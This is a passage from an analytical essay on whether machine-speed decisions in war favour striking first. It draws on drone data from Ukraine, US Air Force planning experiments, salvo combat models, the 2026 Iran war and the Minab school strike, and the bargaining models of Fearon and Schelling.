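Jajcay's own statistics help to separate the effect of slow reactions from that of lost links. The team's drones hit the intended target and exploded on 43% of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. On about 10% the drone hit but the warhead failed. If these categories don't overlap, all other causes, including dead batteries, trees and plain misses, account for roughly 10% of sorties. Slow reactions fall within that remainder, so they can have ruined no more than about one sortie in ten, while lost links ruined more than one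 in three. This is one team's count, for cheap drones with little protection against jamming, but the difference is large.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Typically, the pilot confirms the target and the software flies the last stretch. The software can lock on from around a kilometer away, outside the radius of about 200 to 300 meters that Russian portable jammers cover around a valuable vehicle. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone has to fly without its pilot for about 11 seconds to cross 300 meters of jamming.

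The improvement is probably smaller than those numbers suggest. CSIS relied on interviews, some with companies that make the software, and the pilots it interviewed put the success rate of highly skilled operators at 30 to 50% without the software. The figures also combine several benefits, since the software makes up for poor piloting, keeps working when a hill blocks the radio, and reacts at once. A truck at 60 kilometers an hour moves 33 to 50 meters during a delay of two to three seconds, and CSIS thinks that delay alone may make the software necessary against fast targets.

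Ukrainians mostly say they use AI guidance software to get through interference. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot says a 20-kilometer strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without the extra guidance. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defense ministry cites jamming and dense air defenses as its reasons for putting AI into medium-range drones. The ministry also wants the program as a whole to increase the pace of attacks, but that is a different goal from reacting faster than the enemy. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) likewise treats the guidance as a solution to jamming, and dates its large-scale spread to 2025 for small drones and 2026 for medium-range ones.

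Fiber-optic drones solve the jamming problem while keeping a human pilot. Ten kilometers of cable roughly doubles the price of a drone. The cable also snags on obstacles, and several operators told Jajcay they resist using it. Both armies use it anyway, which suggests that human reaction time was not the main reason drones missed.

In Ukraine, resisting jamming has so far mattered more than saving seconds, and it requires much less autonomy. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn give the example of the TFL-1 in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Once a human has picked the target, this guidance module can keep steering the drone without a link to the operator. In mid-2025, drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

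That may be changing. According to the defense ministry's 2026 account, an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the software takes over navigation and targeting and marks a target once it recognizes one. If jamming covers the whole area, no operator can confirm the target. Jamming could therefore remove human control over targeting even if reaction speed didn't matter.

Ukraine is weaker evidence about fights between drones. A truck doesn't shoot back within a second, and over the strait a South drone might.

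### Plans in eight seconds

Planning an attack takes people many minutes, so software can save more time there than in the decision to fire. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In the August round, seven teams, six of them from industry, had two weeks to build tools that match available weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the software about 400 times faster per plan.

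Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather, which makes them hard to catch. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), is more favorable. It rates the software's accuracy as on par with people's and mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. Both accounts can be right if the human planners also made many mistakes, but Henley gives no error rate for them.

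In the next round, in September, American, Canadian and British operators worked on broader problems, such as how to get a bomber to its target with refueling and protection along the way. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

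This compares the best machine with typical people. Air Force training also doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), and the organizers added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully handle it. But a real war would probably be unfamiliar too, and a gap between 48% and 97% is too wide to dismiss on those grounds. The usual assumption that people are slower but more careful may be wrong for planning.

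A person still has to check the plans. In the August round, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one tool's output. In practice, a commander would look only at the few that the software ranks highest.

People keep the final decision in DASH, so North could cut its planning from 19 minutes to one without an autonomous weapon. American forces reportedly used decision-support software to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran.

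### What the seconds buy

Having an officer check each target adds very little for a gun like the Phalanx. A missile that flies at 300 meters a second covers the last 3 kilometers to the ship in ten seconds. If the officer spends seven of them identifying it, three are left to shoot it down, and almost anything that approaches a warship in wartime at a missile's speed and height is a missile. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that most weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves were, like the Phalanx, defensive. It also found that target-recognition software quickly got worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, where a human check would be more useful.

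The Patriot, a longer-range air defense missile, operates in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired after the system classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery and the jet sent no identification signal in reply. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

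So the crew had time, and using it would have helped, but they trusted the label on the screen. People can also err by distrusting the system. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own wrong judgment.

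The Patriot crew showed what researchers call automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the other participants did so in 9.0%.

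Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for background and skill at the task. Training may not be the reason for the cadets' lower rate, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

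Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The cadets' result is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number expected if it counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 516 therefore seem to include many in which the cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

The cadets' low rate may not carry over to a real command post. The AI's advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, so the cadets had good reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good targeting system would nearly always be right, and its operators would have seen it be right hundreds of times before it mistook a friendly jet for a missile.

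## When faster decisions win a battle

A minute of human deliberation loses a battle only if the enemy can do something decisive in that minute. The second premise is that this happens often when the two forces are otherwise similar. Supporters of machine speed base their case on a serious theory that predates the software.

### Boyd's cycle and hyperwar

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s lecturing officers on how to win wars. He described combat as a cycle in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides, and acts. The faster side gains a little more each time around, because its moves keep changing the situation. The slower side responds to circumstances that no longer exist, and eventually it can't make sense of the battle at all.

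Suppose South's drones regroup every ten seconds, and North bases its orders on information that is a minute old. South's formation has changed six times before an order takes effect. According to Boyd's theory, North's shots are late, and most are also the wrong shots to take.

Boyd's standard example was the air war over Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 climbed better than the American F-86 Sabre, yet American pilots claimed about ten victories for every loss. Boyd credited the Sabre's canopy, which let pilots see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let them switch maneuvers faster. Later estimates of the ratio are much lower, and many American pilots were better trained, so the example is weaker than it once looked.

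In 2017 the retired US Marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain applied Boyd's cycle to AI in their article *On Hyperwar*. They used "hyperwar" to mean fighting in which people have almost no part in the cycle. They expected the cycle to become nearly instantaneous and stressed that software can make a great many decisions at once. The same year, a CNAS report by Elsa Kania described Chinese military writers who anticipated a "battlefield singularity", the point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. If those writers are right, a force that keeps people in the cycle will eventually be unable to take part in the fight.

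Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a detailed study of Boyd's ideas, thinks it is a mistake to reduce them to speed, because Boyd considered orientation the most important step. A side that misreads the situation and acts quickly makes its mistakes sooner. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson argues that the history behind the theory is unsound because Boyd relied on German generals' flattering accounts of their own campaigns. Both criticisms weaken Boyd's general theory of war more than they weaken the claim that quick reactions win dogfights.

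### Decision time and flight time

Suppose A and B detect each other at the same moment, and one hit is enough to destroy either. A's weapon arrives after A's decision time plus the time the weapon spends in flight. A prevents B from replying only if B is still deciding when it arrives:

B's decision time > A's decision time + flight time of A's weapon

Suppose A needs 1 second to decide to fire and B needs 60. If A's missile flies for 180 seconds, it hits at second 181. B fired at second 60, 121 seconds before the impact, so A may well lose its own aircraft too. If the missile flies for only 10 seconds, it hits at second 11 and destroys B's aircraft 49 seconds before B would have fired. A's faster decision stops B from firing only if the flight takes less than 59 seconds, which is a range of about 18 kilometers for a missile that covers 300 meters a second.

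Fast decisions therefore matter most at close range. In a gunfight between aircraft, the bullets arrive in about a second, so nearly all the difference in speed comes from how quickly the pilots decide. This helps explain why a fighter pilot came up with the theory.

In the strait engagement timed earlier, South's software takes one second to fire and its missile takes ten to arrive. A North operator who has to ask a superior takes over a minute to fire and loses. An operator with advance authority takes about seven seconds, and so fires roughly four seconds before South's missile arrives. South's faster software prevents that operator from firing back only if the drones are within about 1.8 kilometers of each other.

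But that assumes one drone against one drone. If forty South drones arrive together and North has five operators, each operator must identify eight drones and finishes the last after 56 seconds. South's speed then prevents North from replying to that last drone at ranges up to about 16 kilometers. Allen and Husain's point about simultaneous decisions is therefore a better argument for machine speed than the few seconds saved in a single duel. North could train more operators, or let one of them approve an attack on a whole formation, which would reduce human control over each target.

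The advantage of firing first also depends on the type of missile. Some radar-guided missiles need the launching aircraft to keep its radar on the target until impact, so destroying the aircraft also wastes any missile it is still guiding. If both sides use such missiles and the flight times are equal, whoever fires first wins at any range. Missiles that can find the target by themselves remove this advantage.

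Finally, A and B may not detect each other at the same moment. Seeing B 30 seconds earlier gives A the same advantage as deciding 30 seconds faster. With the 180-second flight, A would need a head start of more than 121 seconds to prevent a reply. North might therefore do better to buy good sensors than to remove an operator, which would save at most about seven seconds.

### When one salvo is enough

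Fleets and swarms have many weapons, so arriving first wins a battle only if the first blow disables most of the other side. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives a simple way to calculate this. Wayne Hughes taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School and developed the salvo model for ships that fight with missiles, since the older equations assumed continuous gunfire. For one salvo, the model is:

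ships disabled = (missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

The result can't be less than zero or more than the number of ships present. Hughes counts ships out of action rather than ships sunk, because sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it, and a disabled ship is harmless for the rest of the battle.

In a simple example, two identical fleets have three ships each. Each ship fires four accurate missiles, intercepts two, and is out of action after two hits. When one fleet fires its salvo of 12 missiles, the other intercepts 6, and the remaining 6 disable all three of its ships. If the salvo arrives before the other fleet has fired, the attacker wins without losses.

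Better defenses change the result quickly:

| Interceptions per ship | Missiles that get through | Ships disabled | Missiles the survivors can fire back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

With three interceptions per ship, the fleet that fires first still disables half the enemy fleet and easily stops the six missiles fired in return. With four, neither fleet loses a ship, so the order of firing makes no difference. Machine speed may help ships make those extra interceptions.

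Flight time also matters. If the missiles fly for three minutes and the slower fleet takes one minute to decide, both salvos are in the air together. With two interceptions per ship, both fleets lose all their ships, and the faster one gains nothing from its 59-second lead.

*The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) measures how much firing first helps when the first salvo doesn't end the battle. In one example, four ships face five, and every ship can fire four missiles, intercept two and take three hits. If everyone fires at once, the smaller fleet disables two ships and loses all four of its own. If the smaller fleet fires first, it still disables two, but the three survivors then disable only 1.33 of its four ships on average. In this example, a ship that fires first is worth about 1.74 ships that fire second. Firing first wouldn't help against eight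 ships, because they would intercept every missile and then destroy all four attackers.

Armstrong also applies a version with random hits and misses to the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, where American and Japanese carriers attacked each other at about the same time. Attacking first would have helped the Americans more than having another carrier. But deciding faster is only one way to attack first. Armstrong's examples of how navies have done it are strategic surprise, better scouting, better position and longer-ranged weapons. Quick decisions aren't among them, though none of those navies had software that could make decisions for them.

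The model can also be used to check Altmann and Sauer's claim that one swarm could wipe out another within a missile's flight time. In this example, North and South have 200 drones each. Every drone carries one missile, can't intercept anything, and is lost after one hit, and no two missiles hit the same drone. If nine in ten missiles hit, the first salvo destroys 180 drones and the 20 survivors can destroy only 18 in return. If half the missiles hit, the first salvo destroys 100 and the reply destroys 50. The side that fires first is better off in both cases, but only the result with the more accurate missiles resembles a wipeout. The claim is therefore plausible for fragile drones with very accurate missiles and good coordination. Hughes cites a study of past naval battles in which hit rates were often unexpectedly low.

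Hughes acknowledges that a simple model of this kind can reproduce the main results of a past battle only if someone supplies what happened, including who opened fire when and how often they hit. Nobody has those numbers for a future battle, and a more detailed simulation doesn't help, so the salvo model can't be used to predict who would win over the strait. It does support Hughes's more general conclusion that results become less stable, meaning the stronger side wins less reliably, as firepower grows relative to the ability to survive it. Small drones that carry powerful missiles and have no defenses are about as unstable as a force can be, and these are the kind of forces for which a few seconds could plausibly decide a battle.

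### Movement, ammunition, data and politics

A battle is usually part of a longer campaign, and travel time and ammunition supplies limit the campaign's pace, as they would in a runaway fight between drones. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 900 kilometers an hour, so it takes about an hour to reach a target 900 kilometers away, however quickly someone chose it.

Political aims also limit the pace. An article in War on the Rocks describes a case in which a lawful target, a commander responsible for many deaths, is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks. The commander is about to move to an unknown location, but striking now would almost certainly end the talks. Software could warn sooner that the chance to strike was about to pass, but someone would still have to decide whether the commander's death was worth more than the talks. The article acknowledges that an army that falls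 behind its rivals in speed may be at a real disadvantage. It calls for armed forces to redesign human oversight rather than give it up, partly by using AI that challenges proposed targets.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give the most developed version of this objection in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in International Security. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information from data. A decision also needs judgment, which means settling what one wants and how much each possible outcome matters. When prediction becomes easier, armed forces use more of it, so they need more good data and more judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes people more important in war. They also expect opponents to attack the data and to create situations for which the data is a poor guide.

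On their account, automation works well when the data are good and the goal is clear. The Phalanx meets both conditions, so their objection to machine speed is weaker for close defensive fights than for planning a war. The strait falls between these two cases. South's goal may be clear enough, but its drones have to tell North's aircraft from civilian helicopters, and North has a strong incentive to make that difficult.

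### Maven and the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is the largest test so far of AI-assisted targeting. American forces were far stronger than Iran's, and people still approved the attacks, but the war is relevant to broader claims about the advantages of speed. For example, Al-Monitor (2026) reports that a speaker at an event held by Palantir, an American software company, said that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

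Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the main decision-support system American forces used in the war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map, and image-recognition software marks possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems. The retired Marine colonel who first ran the project said people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude helped rank the targets by importance.

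American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but RTÉ cites experts who put it at about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. These estimates probably can't both be right if they measure the same thing. The savings in staff are clearer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which had more than 2,000. So Maven may have reduced the labor of choosing targets more than it increased the number of strikes.

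The pace also fell after the first day. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate. Al-Monitor reports an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Maven didn't become slower, so something else must have held the rate down. Planners had prepared the first day's targets in advance, and commanders may have wanted fewer strikes later. The war also depleted American stocks of Tomahawks, Patriot interceptors and other missiles, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted."

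War on the Rocks divides the first 24 hours by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This figure is misleading because it assumes that people considered the targets one at a time and only after the war began. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says staff assessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within days. Assuming three days and ten teams working around the clock, each target got about 43 minutes, which is still not long for discovering that a building no longer matches its database entry.

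### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's investigation until after the elections. It was still unpublished in late November.

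Officials who took part in the investigation gave the fullest account to Bloomberg, whose report ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The incorrect entry went into Maven with the other possible targets, and Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day.

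The officials also said that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Target-list work that used to take hours had taken several minutes. Nobody from the command's civilian-protection team reviewed the site, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced that team from ten people to one.

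None of this shows that AI chose the school by itself. In Semafor's March article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials said people were at fault. According to the later account, the original error was human, but the software passed it along quickly and some staff trusted the software to catch it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument fits the case well, because the prediction was fast and the data were bad. Better image recognition might not have helped, although Maven had room to improve. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Defense Department data cited by Military Times.

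The time saved on this target also had no obvious military value. The target was a building, which couldn't have moved or shot back during another day of checking. The deadline came from Washington's demand for an overwhelming first day. Software can also be used to check targets when there is time. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some.

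### What the pace achieved

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two weeks later, Cooper said that AI tools were helping American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that before the war, planners had looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. In salvo-model terms, they wanted a first salvo that would go unanswered.

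Iran responded the same day. *Israel and the US strike Iran* (Grajewski, 2026) describes missiles and drones fired at Israel, American bases and US allies in the region. An internal US Army report calls the attacks on American bases in the opening hours the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since World War II, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Defenders intercepted most of the missiles and drones, but an undetected drone killed six soldiers in Kuwait. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. This may also be true, since Iran's response might have been heavier without the first day's strikes, but nobody has shown how much heavier.

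Some of the damage to Iran's missile forces was temporary. According to Ynet's *US intelligence*, American intelligence estimated in early April that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials, who excluded buried launchers, thought only about a quarter were operational. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an American estimate that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. President Trump had put the remaining missiles at 18 or 19%. Iran had reopened almost all of its underground storage sites and repaired some of the missiles. Hughes would recognize why the first salvo fell short, since mobile launchers and deep tunnels let a force absorb many hits and still fire back.

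A ceasefire followed in April, and then a preliminary agreement in June that soon fell apart, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On December 4 a senior Iranian official said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. That seems right about the war as a whole, though a slower campaign with the same aims might not have gone any better.

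## Why being faster differs from gaining by striking first

If machine speed wins battles between otherwise similar forces, a faster enemy worsens North's prospects in any war. That alone is a reason for North to avoid war. It becomes a reason to start one only if North's prospects are much less bad when North fires first. The claim that firing first helps this much is the third premise of the preemption argument, and it doesn't follow from the first two.

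According to Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, crisis stability traditionally depended on the gap between the payoffs for striking first and striking second. South's software could raise both of South's payoffs by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged.

### Fearon's condition

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides. That harm means there should be a settlement both prefer to fighting, but each has to trust the other to keep it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. There is no sheriff, so neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again often helps people cooperate because they can punish cheating later, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

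States have the gunslingers' problem only if striking first improves their odds enough to pay for the war. To see how much is enough, let South's share of the strait run from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it), and measure the costs of war on the same scale. By attacking, South expects to get its chance of winning minus its costs, so it will keep any settlement that gives it at least that much. North reasons the same way about the rest of the strait. A settlement that both will keep exists only if

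South's chance of winning if it strikes first − South's chance if North strikes first ≤ South's costs + North's costs

The table applies this to three versions of the dispute, with war costing each side 0.15.

| | South's chance if South strikes first | South's chance if North strikes first | Gap | South's share in settlements both will keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side is faster | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
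| South is faster, whoever starts | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Speed helps only the side that opens | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | none |

In the first row, South expects 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 from attacking, so it accepts any share of 0.40 or more. North accepts any share for South up to 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

In the second row, South has faster software that helps it equally whether it attacks or defends, so its first-strike advantage hasn't changed. South can now demand at least 0.60, which used to be the most it could get. That is bad for North, but the range of possible settlements is as wide as before. As long as the terms fall inside that range, neither side gains by striking first.

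The third row is the gunslingers' world. South attacks if its share is below 0.60, and North attacks if South's share is above 0.40, so no division keeps both from attacking. With an even split, each side has 0.50 and could expect 0.60 from attacking first. But only one side can go first, and if chance decides which, each can expect only 0.35 from war, less than the 0.50 it had under the split.

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, minus the gap between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first. A speed advantage moves this range up or down, while a first-strike advantage widens the gap and so narrows the range.

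Cheap drones affect this calculation by lowering the costs of war. If war cost each side 0.05 instead of 0.15, the gap of 0.10 in the first row would use up the whole range, leaving an exactly even split as the only settlement. A first-strike advantage that was harmless when war cost more would then be dangerous, even though nobody's software had become faster. This supports Altmann and Sauer's worry about cheap attacks with few casualties better than it supports their worry about speed.

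### When terms lag behind power

The model assumes that both governments know the odds and agree on them, that they don't mind risk, that they can divide the strait in any proportion, and that the winner of a war takes all of it. It also assumes that they can revise the terms when power changes, and this assumption may be the first to fail.

Suppose the two countries agreed on an even split before South automated its drones, and the second row now applies. South has 0.50 of the strait but could expect 0.60 from a war. North should offer South another tenth, which would leave North with 0.40, twice the 0.20 it could expect even from striking first. But if North refuses, South, the faster side, has a reason to attack to get better terms, even if it has no fear of being attacked.

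North might refuse because it doesn't believe South is faster. Fearon points out that states have reasons to exaggerate their strength when they bargain, but also to conceal it, because explaining how they would win a war makes them less likely to win it. Horowitz and colleagues add that the effects of automation are hard to demonstrate before a conflict because automation consists of software. If South demonstrated its drones on camera, North could reasonably suspect that the demonstration was staged.

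The strait may also be hard to divide. If the only workable arrangements are an even split and complete control by one side, no arrangement gives South between 0.60 and 0.80, and the case in the second row could lead to war too. Powell (2006) disagrees with Fearon about such cases, arguing that there are still bargains both sides would prefer to fighting, but that the two sides again can't commit to keeping them.

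Fearon doubts that leaders often face anything like the third row, where one side would want to attack whatever settlement the diplomats reached. Governments have usually lived in peace for years with the weapons they bring to a crisis, so some settlement must have been possible. If machine-speed drones put North and South in the third row, the war should have started soon after the drones arrived.

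Fearon therefore expects first-strike advantages to lead to war mainly by making other problems worse. If the bargaining range is 0.20, the two governments can misjudge each other a little, or make a threat they can't easily take back, and still find terms, but if it is 0.02, almost any mistake puts the terms outside the range. Fearon's claim is more modest than Johnson's and seems more likely to be true.

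### Schelling's burglar

Fearon's condition doesn't depend on how likely either side thinks an attack is, but that is the main thing governments think about in a crisis. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war.

Schelling (1980) gives the example of a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or may think the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either might then shoot, even though both would do so only in self-defense.

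Numbers make it easier to see how much fear this takes. For North, say peace costs nothing, striking an enemy that would have stayed at peace costs 4, and a war in which both sides strike at once costs 7. Being struck while waiting costs L. If p is the probability that South attacks, North's expected costs are:

- if North strikes: 4(1 − p) + 7p = 4 + 3p
- if North waits: Lp

Striking is better when p exceeds 4/(L − 3). If North loses 10 by being struck, it should strike when it thinks an attack is more than 57% likely. If the loss is 20, the threshold falls to 24%, and if it is 8, the threshold rises to 80%. If the loss is 7 or less, North should wait even when it is sure an attack is coming.

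Schelling describes the threshold for attacking as a comparison of two mistakes. If North attacks when South would have kept the peace, North ends up 4 worse off than if it had waited. If North waits and South attacks, North ends up L − 7 worse off than if it had struck. When L is 10, the second difference is 3, so North needs odds of at least 4 to 3 that South will attack to justify attacking.

Schelling found that two calculating players don't keep adding to each other's fear of attack. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or error. In his example, a 20% chance on each side gave neither a reason to attack, but raising one side's chance to 80% made both attack. There was no outcome in between, because fear that isn't strong enough to make either side attack gives the other side nothing more to fear.

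The side with the lower threshold decides the outcome. Suppose North loses 20 if struck and South loses 8, so that their thresholds are 24% and 80%. If each thinks the other has a 15% chance of attacking through error or malfunction, both wait. If the chance of such an attack by South rises to 30%, North strikes. South can work this out, so it now expects an attack with near certainty and strikes as well, despite its high threshold.

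### How fear can build anyway

Schelling then identified several conditions in which fear does compound. A nervous man with a gun becomes more likely to shoot as his fear grows, instead of calculating a threshold for shooting, and the burglar can see his hand shaking. A cabinet that decides by vote can behave in the same way even if every member is calm, because members have different thresholds and the majority may depend on which members are present.

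The case closest to machine speed is an imperfect warning system. Any such system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given amount of money, reducing one error increases the other. When North becomes more worried, it tells its officers to act on weaker evidence. This makes North more likely to attack by mistake. South then has good reason to lower its own standard of evidence, which gives North more to worry about, and this can happen even if both governments are reasonable throughout.

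South's standard of evidence is partly a software setting that determines how much a glint must look like a rocket before its drones shoot. Mutual fear could therefore make Altmann and Sauer's accident more likely without anyone deciding to strike first. The United Nations University (UNU) describes a similar spiral between two AI systems. One adopts a defensive posture, the other classifies this as a sign of imminent attack and reacts, and the reaction seems to confirm the prediction. This is a thought experiment, and the speed of such a spiral would depend on what people let the software change without their approval.

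Fearon finds it farfetched that two states that would both rather wait could fail to resolve this by talking, and he cites Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries don't fall into such a spiral. Schelling reached a similar conclusion about calculating players. These arguments are less reassuring about nervous officers or badly chosen settings, and North and South can't hold talks during a missile's ten-second flight.

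### Who is tempted

Johnson's argument is about a slow side that strikes a fast one. Suppose that neither fleet can intercept missiles, which is the assumption most favorable to the argument. North's operators need a superior's approval to fire, which takes over a minute, while South's drones shoot back in one second. If South strikes first, it destroys North's fleet before North can fire. If North strikes first, South detects the launch and fires back before the missiles arrive, so both fleets lose most of their drones.

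Suppose South wins with probability 0.90 if it strikes first and 0.55 if North does. South is favored either way, but by much less if North strikes first. The gap of 0.35 is larger than the combined costs of 0.30, so no settlement will hold. The third premise can therefore be true. A slow force may have only one chance to fire its missiles, before the enemy fires.

But South has the same incentive to strike first. Doing so raises South's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.90, and North's from 0.10 to 0.45. In Fearon's model the increase is always the same for both sides, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If South's share were 0.72, both would want to attack. Fear of a faster enemy can't explain why South would strike first, and South's better software might well let it fire before North does.

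A difference between the sides appears only in Schelling's version, where North may have a lower threshold because it loses more if it is struck. Even there, a faster enemy also makes attacking more dangerous for North. The example gave North a loss of 4 for striking an enemy that had no plans to attack, which is about right if the enemy is caught unprepared. Against drones that fire back within a second, that loss might be 10, and the loss if both sides strike might be 12. North's threshold would then be 10/(10 + 20 − 12), or 56%, instead of 24%.

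North can remove most of the temptation to strike first without buying autonomous drones. If it authorizes its operators in advance to return fire, their missiles can leave before South's arrive, except at very close range or in a mass attack, so who fires first matters much less. In exchange, North's leaders would accept a greater risk that an operator with a few seconds to look at a screen starts a war by accident.

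### Fast defenses

Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) opens with the familiar claim that in war, speed kills. In one of its examples, a ship avoids a volley of missiles by sinking an enemy vessel first. In another, an armored vehicle's automatic system detects a rocket-propelled grenade, tracks it, and fires at it to stop it before the crew knows about it. Speed put pressure on the ship's captain to shoot, because firing first was the only way to be safe, but it lets the vehicle's crew wait to see whether the people ahead are hostile.

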